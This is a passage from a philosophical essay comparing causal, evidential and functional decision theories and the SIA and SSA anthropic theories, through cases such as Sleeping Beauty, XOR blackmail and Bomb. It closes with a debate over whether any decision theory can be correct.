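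He offers a separate argument for updating. If a given world is actual, the probability that I exist and have my evidence is the probability that I exist in that world multiplied by the share of its observers who have that evidence. This gives SSA with all observers in the reference class if I was certain to exist, and SIA if my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers. The argument doesn't use bets, but it assumes that I could have been any of the observers, which people who use a minimal reference class can reject.

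One reader of the post compared DiGiovanni's combination of SIA and EDT to a recipe for purple paint. We can add the red before or after the blue, but adding it both times spoils the color. On this view, we can count Beauty's second awakening in the probabilities or in the stakes, but counting it in both gives the wrong odds. DiGiovanni answers that SIA is about belief and EDT is about choice, so they don't serve the same purpose. He also denies that his goal is to bet as he would have wanted to beforehand. The comparison works only for someone who already accepts the Sunday price as correct.

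Carlsmith, who defends SIA, also separates believing from betting. When he asks whether the universe contains vast numbers of people like him, he wants to know what is true, not which bets to take. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, he says he has been surprised by how willing people are to adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, "instead of just, you know, betting that way". In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, someone who wants to leave the $1,000 behind can do so without persuading herself that she can't see the million. Carlsmith mostly leaves betting out of his case for SIA, because how someone should bet also depends on her decision theory, her concern for her copies, and any commitments she would have wanted to make.

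Philosophers still argue about Beauty's credence without using bets. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams, and that her credence in heads is 1/2 while she is dreaming. When she then learns that she has been woken today, her credence should fall below 1/2. Ackermans claims to use only principles of rationality that his opponents accept.

### What a price reveals

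Armstrong notes that we can't work out Beauty's anthropic framework and her decision theory separately by observing what she does. The table below gives the highest price she will pay for the original ticket under three goals. If she follows CDT and cares about the average, she counts only half of a ticket's profit on tails, because she buys it in one of two awakenings.

| | Total over awakenings | Average over awakenings | Present awakening only |
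|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 1/3, CDT | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence 1/2, EDT | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence 1/3, EDT | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Credence 1/2, CDT | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Prices of 2/3 and 1/2 each fit five of these twelve packages. Either price can come from a thirder or a halfer, and from a follower of CDT or of EDT. If we knew that Beauty followed CDT and wanted the highest total, we could infer from a price of 1/2 that she was a halfer. But we would have to learn her decision theory and her goal from something other than the price.

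The table also shows that the disagreement isn't only about goals, since bettors in the same column want the same thing but pay different prices. Judged from Sunday, the prices in the first two rows are right whether Beauty cares about the total or the average, and those in the last two are wrong. Someone who accepts that standpoint can therefore reject the packages in the last two rows, but still can't tell whether 1/3 or 1/2 is the right credence. Conitzer's rooms separate the first two packages, since only the follower of EDT loses money there. But halfers and thirders have the same credences in those rooms, so her loss isn't evidence against being a halfer.

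## How do people compare these theories in practice?

People who compare decision theories usually look for a case where the theories disagree and ask which verdict seems right. Isaacs and Levinstein call this the standard method in decision theory. But intuitions differ, and every sensible theory is optimal by its own standard. They therefore think the best argument against a theory is a case that makes its standard look foolish.

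### Verdicts on cases

The smoking lesion is meant to show that EDT wrongly recommends giving up a harmless pleasure because indulging in it would be a bad sign. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" argues that EDT doesn't recommend this. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by affecting what they want, and a person can notice what she wants before she acts.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have the lesion. Of those 200, 160 have an urge to smoke, as do 160 of the other 800. Only people with the urge smoke, and three quarters of them do.

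| | Number | With the lesion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| Non-smokers | 760 | 80 | 10.5% |
| Non-smokers who feel the urge | 80 | 40 | 50% |

Smokers are far more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion. But someone who has noticed the urge already knows that her chance of having the lesion is 50%, and smoking gives her no further evidence about it. EDT then allows her to smoke.

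Eells used the same reasoning to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor also works from beliefs and desires that the agent can feel. Anyone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and one-boxing needs the defence to work in the smoking case and fail in Newcomb's problem. That could happen if the prediction tracks the choice itself more closely than any feeling that comes before it. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem, but they say it can't help with their own case of the kidnapped John, where the evidence comes from what he actually chooses.

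XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein introduced, is also aimed at EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and writes a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she would pay on getting the letter. ("XOR" is a programmer's name for "one or the other but not both".) If he never makes a mistake and 1% of houses have termites, the results for 10,000 homeowners of each kind are:

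| | Would pay (EDT) | Would refuse (CDT or FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Homeowners who get the letter | 9,900 | 100 |
| Loss per person who gets the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss across all 10,000 | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Followers of CDT and FDT refuse to pay, because paying only changes who gets the letter and doesn't remove any termites. Heighn, in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, calls this perhaps the clearest counterexample to EDT. Another participant in that discussion defends paying. He argues that once the letter has arrived, either the house has termites and the owner doesn't pay, or it has none and she does. He is right about the possibilities, but whether someone agrees that she should pay depends on whether they compare only people who got letters or all homeowners, with or without letters. An evidentialist who chose a policy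 before any letter came would also refuse, so the case counts only against followers of EDT who decide after seeing the letter.

MacAskill offers Bomb as a counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would have left it empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining what she predicted and what she did. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

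Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, while under FDT she should take the left box despite the bomb in it. Defenders explain FDT's verdict by pointing out that people who follow the theory almost never face this situation. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left box, about one finds a bomb in it, and the rest save $100 each.

Critics answer that it has happened to this agent. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of an online debate about FDT, objects more generally that a theory that tells you to cut off your legs for no reason is wrong, even if the type of agent who does so is better off on average. The two sides agree on what happens in Bomb and on the agent's goals, but they disagree about whether to judge her choice from within the situation she faces.

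Even a strong intuition about a case may not show which decision theory is correct. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that intuitions depend on how much is at stake according to each theory. In one example, a transparent box holds a stick of gum, and an opaque box holds a million doses of a life-saving cure if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box. One-boxing seems right. In a second example, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and the gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Here two-boxing seems right. In both cases EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, so neither theory fits both intuitions. The paper also reports an experiment in which people one-boxed more often when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT.

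If they are right, Bomb is weaker evidence than it looks. FDT implies that only $100 is at stake, while its rivals imply that a life is, so even someone who thought FDT was probably correct might feel that she should avoid the bomb. XOR blackmail is a better test in this respect. A follower of EDT thinks $999,000 depends on paying, while a causalist thinks only $1,000 depends on refusing. People who still find it obvious that the homeowner should refuse can't be reacting to the larger stakes.

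### Tables of theories and problems

Once people have enough cases, they arrange them in a table. Comparisons on LessWrong classify theories by three features: whether they evaluate acts or policies, whether they first update on the agent's observations, and whether their "if" is causal, evidential or about the output of an algorithm. A second table lists, for each pair of theories, a problem on which they differ. For example, timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, uses the algorithmic "if" but updates on observations. An agent following it therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads, while an FDT agent pays.

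Such a table grades nobody. It becomes a contest only when someone adds a column of right answers.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail, with the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
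| Bomb | Right | Right | Left |

If a causalist fills in the right answers, CDT scores 6, EDT 3 and FDT 2. If a defender of FDT fills them in, FDT scores 6, CDT 2 and EDT 1. An undecided reader who answers by intuition might take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke, and ignore the letter, but take both transparent boxes, keep her $100 when Omega asks for it, and avoid the bomb. By her answers, CDT scores 5, EDT 4 and FDT 3. If the table had left out the transparent boxes, the mugging and the bomb, FDT would have scored 3 out of 3, CDT 2 and EDT 1. The choice of rows can therefore change which theory wins, even if the answers stay the same.

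The verdicts themselves are also open to dispute. The tickle defence would change EDT's answer about smoking, and FDT's answers depend on its unfinished account of what follows from an algorithm's output. Heighn, a defender of FDT, says in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that MacAskill's critique is wrong about what FDT implies when no predictor is involved and something like a lesion influences both the contents of the box and people's tendency to one-box. The table is still useful for finding such disputes because it requires each side to commit to an answer.

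### Weighing the costs of SIA and SSA

People compare anthropic theories by weighing whole lists of their strange results. In his case for SIA, for example, Joe Carlsmith admits from the start that the Presumptuous Philosopher is a serious problem for the theory, but argues that SSA's problems are worse.

One of them is apparent telekinesis. Suppose you are the only person alive, and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. Ordinary physics gives a 99% chance that it will hit. You firmly intend to create 999,999 more people if it does, and none if it doesn't. Let SSA's reference class include everyone who ever lives. Your evidence, as the first person, then belongs to one person in a million if the boulder hits, and to the only person there is if it misses:

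Weight of a hit: 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00000099

Weight of a miss: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Under SSA, forming the intention lowers your credence that the boulder will hit to about one in 10,000, although you know that your intention can't move the boulder. Under SIA, your credence stays at 99%, because exactly one person has your present evidence whether or not the boulder hits. The same SSA calculation can make you nearly certain how a fair coin will land before anyone has tossed it.

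SSA also favours solipsism, the view that no other minds exist. The fraction of observers who have your evidence is one if you are the only observer, but may be one in ten billion if there are ten billion observers. In that case, a follower of SSA who began with a one-in-a-billion credence in solipsism would end up about 91% confident of it.

Carlsmith further objects that SSA is sensitive to differences that seem irrelevant, such as whether other people never existed or were created and then killed. Suppose God tosses a coin to decide how many people to create in numbered rooms, and you know you are in room 1. If God creates ten people on tails and only you on heads, SSA gives heads a probability of 10/11. If God instead creates ten people on heads too, and then kills the other nine, all ten belong to the reference class, so SSA gives heads 1/2.

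A defender of SSA can avoid many of these results by choosing another reference class. If the class contains only observers with exactly your evidence, your intention no longer affects your opinion about the boulder. But SSA with a class that small had trouble accounting for how you learn from a reliable calculator. Carlsmith also complains that nobody has explained what a reference class is or what makes one correct, and he argues that Bostrom's attempt to escape the bad results by varying the class fails.

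SIA also has trouble with infinite universes. Read naively, it makes a person certain that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many observers with her evidence, and gives her little guidance about which infinite universe she is in. Carlsmith replies that infinities are a problem for SSA too, though perhaps a smaller one. He concludes that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning unless someone finds a better theory than SIA or SSA, which he calls "Anthropic Theory X". He suspects that any such theory would keep SIA's answer of 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty, and that this answer is closely tied to some of SIA's bad results.

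Carlsmith argues that SSA leads to scientific presumptuousness comparable to SIA's, trying to show that this problem doesn't favor SSA. A defender of SSA can check that claim without agreeing about how bad presumptuousness is. Other arguments depend on how much weight each implication gets. Bostrom treats the Presumptuous Philosopher as a refutation of SIA, whereas Carlsmith would rather accept that result than SSA's implication about swerving boulders, and there is no common scale for comparing how absurd the two are. Philosophers have the same difficulty in population ethics, where some accept that an enormous number of barely good lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones because the alternatives seem worse to them.

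Preferring a theory without arbitrary parts is a value only in the wide sense. Carlsmith's list depends on what makes a belief reasonable, not on whether the puppy's owner is selfish or how anyone adds up the welfare of copies.

### Counting heads

Someone who can't choose between two theories by comparing their drawbacks might ask what experts think. MacAskill and colleagues say that CDT has more adherents than EDT, citing the survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. They use the survey to argue that nobody should be close to certain of either theory, since a substantial number of well-informed people disagree. They don't treat the majority view as a reason to follow CDT.

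A majority opinion is stronger evidence when its members reached their views separately. If each of 101 people had a 60% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But philosophers read the same papers and often learn about Newcomb's problem from the same few arguments. If those arguments contain a mistake, most philosophers will repeat it. We also can't check decision theorists' track record the way we can check weather forecasters'.

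We also can't count a theory's supporters by counting verdicts, because one-boxers may follow EDT, FDT or an updateless theory, or simply have a hunch. The results depend on whom we ask. Heighn's opponent in the debate about FDT says that he doesn't know of a single academic decision theorist who accepts it, and that the ones he asks laugh. Heighn answers that they should write up a critique. (Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher who co-wrote the kidnapping case, had in fact published a paper with Soares on FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.) A poll on LessWrong, where FDT's founders wrote, would probably give quite different results.

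It isn't even clear that we should defer to people who are as well informed as we are. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* discusses the rule that everyone should give equal weight to the opinions of their intellectual peers. It argues that because peers disagree about the rule itself, anyone who follows it must be less than certain of it, and that its advice then becomes incoherent in a wide range of cases. We can avoid this problem by treating disagreement in surveys as a reason to give several theories some credence, without adopting a formula for how much.

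### Hedging between theories

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person who gives several decision theories some credence should hedge, weighing each theory's recommendation by how likely the theory is to be correct and how much is at stake under it. Suppose a transparent box holds $980,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw that she would take only the opaque box. Under EDT, taking one box and taking both are equally good, since each has a conditional expected value of $990,000. Under CDT, taking only the opaque box forgoes $980,000. It therefore seems clear that someone who is 90% confident in EDT should take both boxes, since she loses nothing by EDT's standard.

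They also imagine that a book has arrived from the year 10,000, containing a proof of the correct decision theory that would convince any reader. It costs $5, and ten lives may depend on the choice. Refusing to buy it seems reckless. Yet according to EDT, one-boxing straight away is better than paying $5 and then one-boxing, and according to CDT, the same is true of two-boxing. If a person ought simply to follow the correct theory, whichever it is, she shouldn't buy the book.

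The "Evidentialist's Wager" applies hedging to Newcomb's problem with a cure for a fatal disease. A transparent box holds one dose, and an opaque box holds ten if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the stakes are

EDT: 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 lives in favour of one box

CDT: 1 life in favour of both boxes

Someone with only a 5% credence in EDT should so far take both boxes, because 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44 is less than 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. But the universe is probably very big, and other people may face similar choices and reason in similar ways. Suppose there are 1,025 such people, and that her taking one box makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to do the same. By EDT's reckoning this adds 1,025 × 0.01 × 8.8, or about 90 lives, and brings the stakes to 99. CDT's stakes stay at 1, since she has no influence on the others. Now

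One box: 0.05 × 99 = 4.95

Both boxes: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

and hedging tells her to follow the theory she thinks is 95% likely to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think the number of people who might one day exist is so large that altruists should generally act as EDT recommends. They say the argument works just as well for FDT.

Comparing 4.95 with 0.95 requires a common scale for the two theories' stakes. Suppose we instead divide each theory's stakes by the gap between its best and worst options in this choice, so that each has stakes of 1. One-boxing then gets 0.05 and two-boxing 0.95, however many distant people there are, and she takes both boxes. In a choice between two options, this method always gives the same answer as the theory with the higher credence.

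MacAskill and colleagues defend their scale by arguing that EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved should count for the same amount under both. They add that even if we have to construct an agent's values from her preferences, a theorem of Joyce's lets us construct the same values for both theories. Tarsney argues that moral theories can often be compared precisely when they share enough principles. EDT and CDT seem to share more principles than most rival moral theories do.

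One could object that this scale is biased towards EDT. Philosophers who hedge between total and average utilitarianism face a similar problem. If the two theories agree about the value of helping one person in a world with only one inhabitant, the stakes in any crowded world will be far higher under total utilitarianism, which will nearly always outweigh the average view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes favours CDT. In one of their cases, an agent plays for a good charity, while her evil twin, who always decides as she does, plays for a harmful one with prizes half as large. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT, while the twin reduces those under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, so the scale doesn't favour EDT by definition. But they also think such cases are rare in a large universe, so someone who wants each theory to have a comparable influence on her decisions will still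 object.

She can object without valuing any outcome differently. EDT's 99 lives measure how good the news would be, while CDT's one life measures what the act would bring about. Valuing lives equally under both theories doesn't settle the exchange rate between a unit of news and a unit of effect. A one-to-one rate is the natural choice, but it is another assumption about how to decide. MacAskill and colleagues can relax it in an infinite universe, because EDT's stakes grow without limit as we consider larger regions and overtake CDT's at any fixed rate. But the method that gives both theories stakes of 1 has no fixed rate, so it still gives a different answer. The principle they use to compare infinite universes also conflicts with the idea that one world is better than another if it contains the same people, some of them are better off, and none are worse off.

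Another objection to the Wager, raised by critics on LessWrong, is that the universe may contain as many evil twins as good ones. If the agent expects equal numbers, the news about distant choices cancels out, EDT's stakes return to 8.8, and she takes both boxes at 5% credence in EDT. MacAskill and colleagues say that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But her expectations are what matter, and she could think a surplus of either kind equally likely even if the true numbers are unequal. A better reply is that she is herself an example of someone with her values who decides as she does, which gives her some reason to expect others like her. At 5% credence, a surplus of only about 116 good twins is enough for her to take one box if each correlation is worth one percentage point.

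Someone who thinks XOR blackmail refutes EDT might give EDT no credence, which would leave nothing to hedge. But giving it no credence is a very confident response to one case. It also wouldn't protect two-boxing, because FDT refuses to pay the letter-writer and also supports the Wager.

A person unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge. She might give some credence to the rival rule of always following the theory she finds most likely. She would then need a third rule to choose between that rule and hedging, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for their purposes that it can be solved.

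The Wager also assumes that the agent is altruistic. If she cares only about her own doses, the other 1,025 people add nothing to EDT's stakes. So, unlike the verdicts on XOR blackmail and Bomb, its conclusion depends on values in the narrow sense as well as on a view about how to compare theories.

### Is this reflective equilibrium?

Philosophers often describe their method as *reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls made famous. They start with judgements about cases and with general principles, and revise both until they fit together. Carlsmith's argument matches this description well. He gives up the judgement that the Presumptuous Philosopher must be wrong because he can't find an acceptable principle that preserves it along with his other judgements. The move from timeless decision theory to FDT instead changed the theory to fit the judgement that one should pay in counterfactual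 mugging.

The name fits the public debate less well. Each side has mostly kept its principle and found a reason to discount the awkward case: the agent can feel the tickle, the letter has already arrived, or almost nobody meets the bomb. Sometimes the reason is a discovery about the case, as the tickle defence would be if lesions work through urges. Other times it restates the theory, as when a defender of EDT says that only people holding letters count.

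Surveys and hedging don't produce an equilibrium either. A survey records the views other people have reached, and hedging is a way to decide how to act before reaching an equilibrium. Even a person who carries out the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly ends up with principles that fit her own starting judgements, so a causalist and a defender of FDT who start from different judgements about Bomb can both reach equilibrium and still disagree.

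## Does the lack of a neutral score mean that no theory is correct?

A decision theory could be correct even if no neutral test could show that it is. Some people disagree, and when a dispute about decision theory survives reflective equilibrium, they conclude that neither side is right because no test could settle it. But nobody can find out whether an even number of people sneezed in Rome on some day in the year 100, and the number was still either even or odd.

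In the Roman case, though, we know what kind of fact we can't find out. Two people considering Newcomb's problem can know everything about the boxes, the predictor and the agent, and still disagree about what she should do. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, calls the view that there are things we should do or believe *realism*, and its denial *anti-realism*. Some anti-realists think that every claim about what people should do is false. Others think that such sentences only express attitudes, so that "you should take one box" expresses approval of one-boxing rather than stating a fact. Garfinkel writes that if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct.

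### From "no neutral score" to "no fact"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, the post that lists eight readings of "better", uses an analogy to get from the lack of a neutral score to the claim that no theory is correct. Computer scientists have several models of computation. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, while a register machine keeps numbers in separate slots. Nobody asks which model is the true one, because people use whichever suits their question. The post says there is no reason to treat decision theories differently. It argues that once someone says exactly what "better" means, the best theory follows from the definition and nothing is left to dispute. For instance, CDT does best by definition if we are asking about a miracle at the moment of choice. The post presents this as a strong initial case, not a proof. It adds that if English speakers turned out to share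 one hidden definition, we would have learned something about English but nothing important about the world.

Wei Dai describes the same inference in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. He thinks there may be no facts about what is rational. For example, perhaps no decision theory does best in every situation, and people have no agreed way to tell which one does best overall.

One reader of the anti-realist post objected that computer scientists do rank their models. For example, a Turing machine can check whether a string of any length contains as many a's as b's, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't do. The reader expected some decision theories to be better than others in the same way. But computer scientists agree to rank models by which problems they can solve. To rank decision theories by that standard, we would need to agree on what counts as solving Newcomb's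 problem.

Garfinkel, who has some sympathy for realism, explains why the anti-realist argument is hard to answer. He asks three questions about Newcomb's problem. How much should we expect an agent to get if we learn that she takes one box? Would she get more if she took both and the contents stayed the same? Would she get more if she had been born a two-boxer and everything else at her birth had been the same? Nearly everyone answers "a million dollars", "yes" and "no". If there are no other kinds of question, he can't see what is left for people to disagree about. They might feel differently about one-boxing, as people do about tennis, without disagreeing about any fact.

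Realists think those answers still leave open what she should do. Garfinkel illustrates this with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The devil makes an offer to a man who is at the end of his life and cares only about pleasure and pain. If the man accepts a year of certain torture, he gets a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure is one year, which exactly cancels the torture, so the lollipop makes the offer very slightly better than nothing. One theorist tells him to accept because he should maximise expected value, while another tells him to refuse because he should avoid such risks.

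The two theorists agree about every probability and about how good or bad each outcome is. If "he should accept" just meant "accepting has the higher expected value", the first theorist's claim would be trivial and the second would be denying something obvious. Yet they seem to really disagree, so the anti-realist can't assume that replacing "better" with a precise quantity preserves the question people were asking.

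That doesn't show that the question has an answer. An anti-realist can agree that people are asking about something beyond expected value but deny that it exists. Garfinkel himself finds one argument for anti-realism especially hard to counter. The philosopher Sharon Street points out that natural selection shaped our intuitions about what we should do but had no way to select them for being true. If there are facts about what we should do, it is unclear why our intuitions would match them.

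### Could decision theory be like early chemistry?

Another reader of the anti-realist post compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People had the four classical elements, metalworking, distillation and alchemy. Each was useful for some purposes, and none might have seemed best. Then chemists discovered elements and molecules, and no earlier scheme came close to theirs in accuracy or usefulness. Decision theory has already gained probability theory, a theory of utility and the concept of equilibrium in games. The reader thought more such discoveries were very likely, because the field is still so confused and has made so much progress recently.

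A third reader replied that the comparison works only if decision theory has a purpose, as chemistry had the purpose of making useful materials. Most people who argue about decision theory don't state a purpose. When they debate whether EDT gives them a reason to cooperate with people in distant parts of the multiverse, they seem to be asking what is rational, not which theory would be a useful tool.

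Decision theorists also lack the shared measurements that chemists had even before they agreed on a scheme. An alchemist and a chemist could both weigh what went into a flask and what came out, and nothing in alchemy gave the alchemist a reason to reject the scales. CDT and EDT, by contrast, don't make rival predictions about how much money anyone will take home. Still, the comparison with chemistry gives us a reason not to treat the present disagreement as permanent, because a better concept might one day satisfy both sides. No measurement could show that it was right, so they would probably accept it for explaining their judgements.

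### Arguing from principles

Most academic causalists argue that an act is no better for being correlated with good things it can't affect, and they have never relied on a score to show this. Evidentialists argue that an agent's beliefs about causes matter to her choice only because they help her predict what will happen if she makes it. In Newcomb's problem, they think that once she knows how likely she is to get the million if she takes one box, her beliefs about what causes what are no longer relevant to her choice.

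People on one side of a dispute sometimes revise their own principles. The usual argument for two-boxing relies on *causal dominance*, roughly the principle that one shouldn't choose an option if another is better however the things outside one's control turn out. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, claim that this principle is false and give counterexamples. They still defend two-boxing, but with a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. Their argument would be hard to understand if causalists had just picked a quantity to maximise, since a stipulation has no counterexamples. An anti-realist could reply that Spencer and Wells are only working out what they find convincing.

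Evidentialists have similar arguments. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money as often as he likes. He tries to fool the predictor by reaching for one box and then lunging for the other, deceiving himself, and taking hallucinogens, but the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, he thinks, he would feel that only two results were available, $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. He finds this persuasive, but he accepts that a causalist can describe the same rounds differently, by saying that he left $1,000 behind each time he took one box.

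At most one of these lines of argument can be sound, because their conclusions conflict. Realists can accept that neither persuades everyone. Garfinkel points out that the universe is billions of years old although some people remain unconvinced, and he knows of no moral realist who claims that some argument would convince every possible mind. This answers the objection that a true theory would have been accepted by now. But each side rejects a premise of the other's argument, and the realist still has to explain how anyone could find out which premise is true.

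Many people already reason as if there were a correct theory to find. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, starts from the thought that learning the correct decision theory would be useful, since better decisions should on balance turn out better. MacAskill and colleagues also recommend hedging based on one's credence in each decision theory, such as 5% in EDT. If no theory is correct, it isn't clear what that 5% measures. It might measure how strongly someone is drawn to EDT, but Garfinkel notes that philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes can serve as probabilities.

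### Induction, Occam's razor and logic

If the lack of a neutral test meant that no decision theory is correct, the same would follow for much else, including induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue. We can't justify induction by saying that it has worked so far, because that is a reason to trust it in future only if patterns continue. Someone who expected patterns to break would conclude from the same record that induction will fail and that her own method, which has always failed, will succeed.

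Occam's razor has the same difficulty. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite Yudkowsky's example of the hypothesis that the razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. Everything observed up to that date fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that the razor always works. We reject it because it is more complicated, but that reasoning already uses the razor. Even in logic, any argument for accepting the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" will probably use that rule.

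Few people conclude that expecting the sun to rise is no more reasonable than expecting it not to. Parfit adds that if there are no facts about what we should believe, it can't be a fact that we should believe anti-realism. He grants that this may not refute the sceptic, whose argument might succeed even while undermining itself.

Still, almost everyone accepts induction, whereas views on Newcomb's problem depend a good deal on which communities people belong to. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* notes that philosophical training is associated with a shift towards two-boxing, while nearly all the posts about decision theory on LessWrong had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. If someone learns that she would probably hold the opposite view had she studied elsewhere, she has some reason to doubt her own.

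An anti-realist who commented on Garfinkel's post thought that agreement proves little. He asked whether anyone could explain, without assuming induction, what aliens who rejected it would be getting wrong. Perhaps humans agree about induction only because it feels compelling to all of them. He added that realists should stop using examples that everyone accepts, since realists need to explain how there can be a fact of the matter when disagreement never ends.

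Besides being popular, induction has the advantage that we can explain why creatures that rely on it tend to survive. Their expectations about food and predators were often correct. This explanation itself uses induction, so it wouldn't persuade the aliens, but it gives the rest of us a consistent account of why induction tends to give us true beliefs. Nothing comparable explains why our intuitions about near-perfect predictors would be reliable. Even if our ancestors often predicted one another, their success would be evidence about which dispositions were beneficial, and causalists deny that this settles which acts are rational.

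On the other hand, it is unfair to compare the most secure part of induction with the most disputed part of decision theory. Nobody disputes that a person who wants money should take $10 over $5 when nothing else depends on it. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare in practice, and that we can often deal with them by changing another part of the problem's description. People who all use Occam's razor disagree about how to measure simplicity, and some logicians reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. So decision theory as a whole may be no worse off than induction or logic. But the dispute between CDT, EDT and FDT falls entirely within the disputed part of decision theory, where the appeal to induction and logic helps the realist least.

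A person could therefore be a realist about some of these subjects and not others. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* makes the general point that anti-realism isn't equally plausible in every domain. Garfinkel would ask for a reason to treat the subjects differently, because he thinks nearly all the standard arguments against moral facts apply just as well to facts about rationality.

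### Reflection without realism

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that we can't use "winning" to decide which principles to adopt. They don't claim that one set of principles is objectively correct, and they say that in some sense anything probably goes. But they think we can still argue about our principles of belief and choice, as we do in ethics. A person who cares only about her neighbours can ask whether she really wants distance to matter so much, and she may change her mind without supposing that she has discovered a moral fact. Similarly, a causalist might ask whether she can still accept her principle when it implies that she should defect against an exact copy of herself.

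Carlsmith takes a similar view of Newcomb's problem. He is convinced that he should take one box, but is not very attached to the idea that this is the only rational choice. He thinks two-boxing is rational in one sense and one-boxing in another, and he doesn't see what it would mean to ask which sense is the real one. He is less relaxed about the twin prisoner's dilemma, where defecting seems "pretty crazy" to him. He also warns that people who hold this position may be tempted to announce that CDT is wrong, then retreat to saying that everyone has their own way of choosing when critics raise an awkward consequence of the reply they prefer to CDT. If they mean only that they reject CDT, they should say so from the start.

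Another reader of Garfinkel's post defended the use of words like "should" by people who doubt realism. A physicist can say that two events happened at the same time, although there is no absolute simultaneity, because listeners understand which frame of reference she means. In the same way, "one-boxing is better" could be short for a claim about a particular standard. This explains much of what people say. But two physicists who use different frames can convert each other's measurements without choosing between the frames, whereas an agent in front of two boxes has to act on one standard or another.

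Reflection may not lead people to agree, either. Dai considers the possibility that what people conclude when they reflect on what they want depends on the order in which they meet the arguments, or on whether they had coffee first. If reflection on principles works like that, this middle position can give each person a way to improve her view but can't guarantee that two people will reach the same one.

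### Is choosing a decision theory like choosing a goal?

If people choose a decision theory by asking which principles they can endorse, the choice begins to look like choosing a goal. An agent's decision theory and its goals are also hard to tell apart from outside. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision* describes two hypothetical AI systems that both decide against occupying many star systems, for different reasons. One might do so because of a tacit bargain with agents it will never meet, and an observer could easily mistake that for a moral scruple.

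People can also care about how they decide. One reader of the anti-realist post described buying a luxury car for $10,000, swapping it and $5 for a motorcycle, swapping that and another $5 for a sports car, and selling the sports car for $9,995. The buyer ends up $15 poorer and looks exploited, but he enjoyed driving all three. If it is reasonable to value the process as well as the result, someone might value being the kind of person who takes one box.

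But that would give her an unusual goal rather than a different decision theory. She would take one box for the pleasure of it, and a causalist could tell her to do so if the pleasure was worth more than $1,000 to her. A goal also can't replace a decision theory. An agent who wants both money and to be a one-boxer still needs a rule for getting from her desires to an act, and a desire to follow a certain rule is just one more desire to weigh. Decision theorists also treat the two differently in practice since, as Carlsmith notes, they rarely object to what an agent wants but constantly object to how she pursues it.

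In any case, the comparison wouldn't show that the choice is arbitrary. In the first of Dai's alternatives, there are facts about both which preferences to have and which decision theory to use, and advanced civilisations tend to discover them.

Someone who thinks her decision theory is only a matter of what she endorses can still be wrong about it by her own standards. She may misapply it, or she may endorse it because she hasn't seen what it implies, as with the causalist who buys a box in Adversarial Offer and immediately regards the purchase as a mistake. If she adopted the theory because she expected it to make her rich, she may find that it doesn't.

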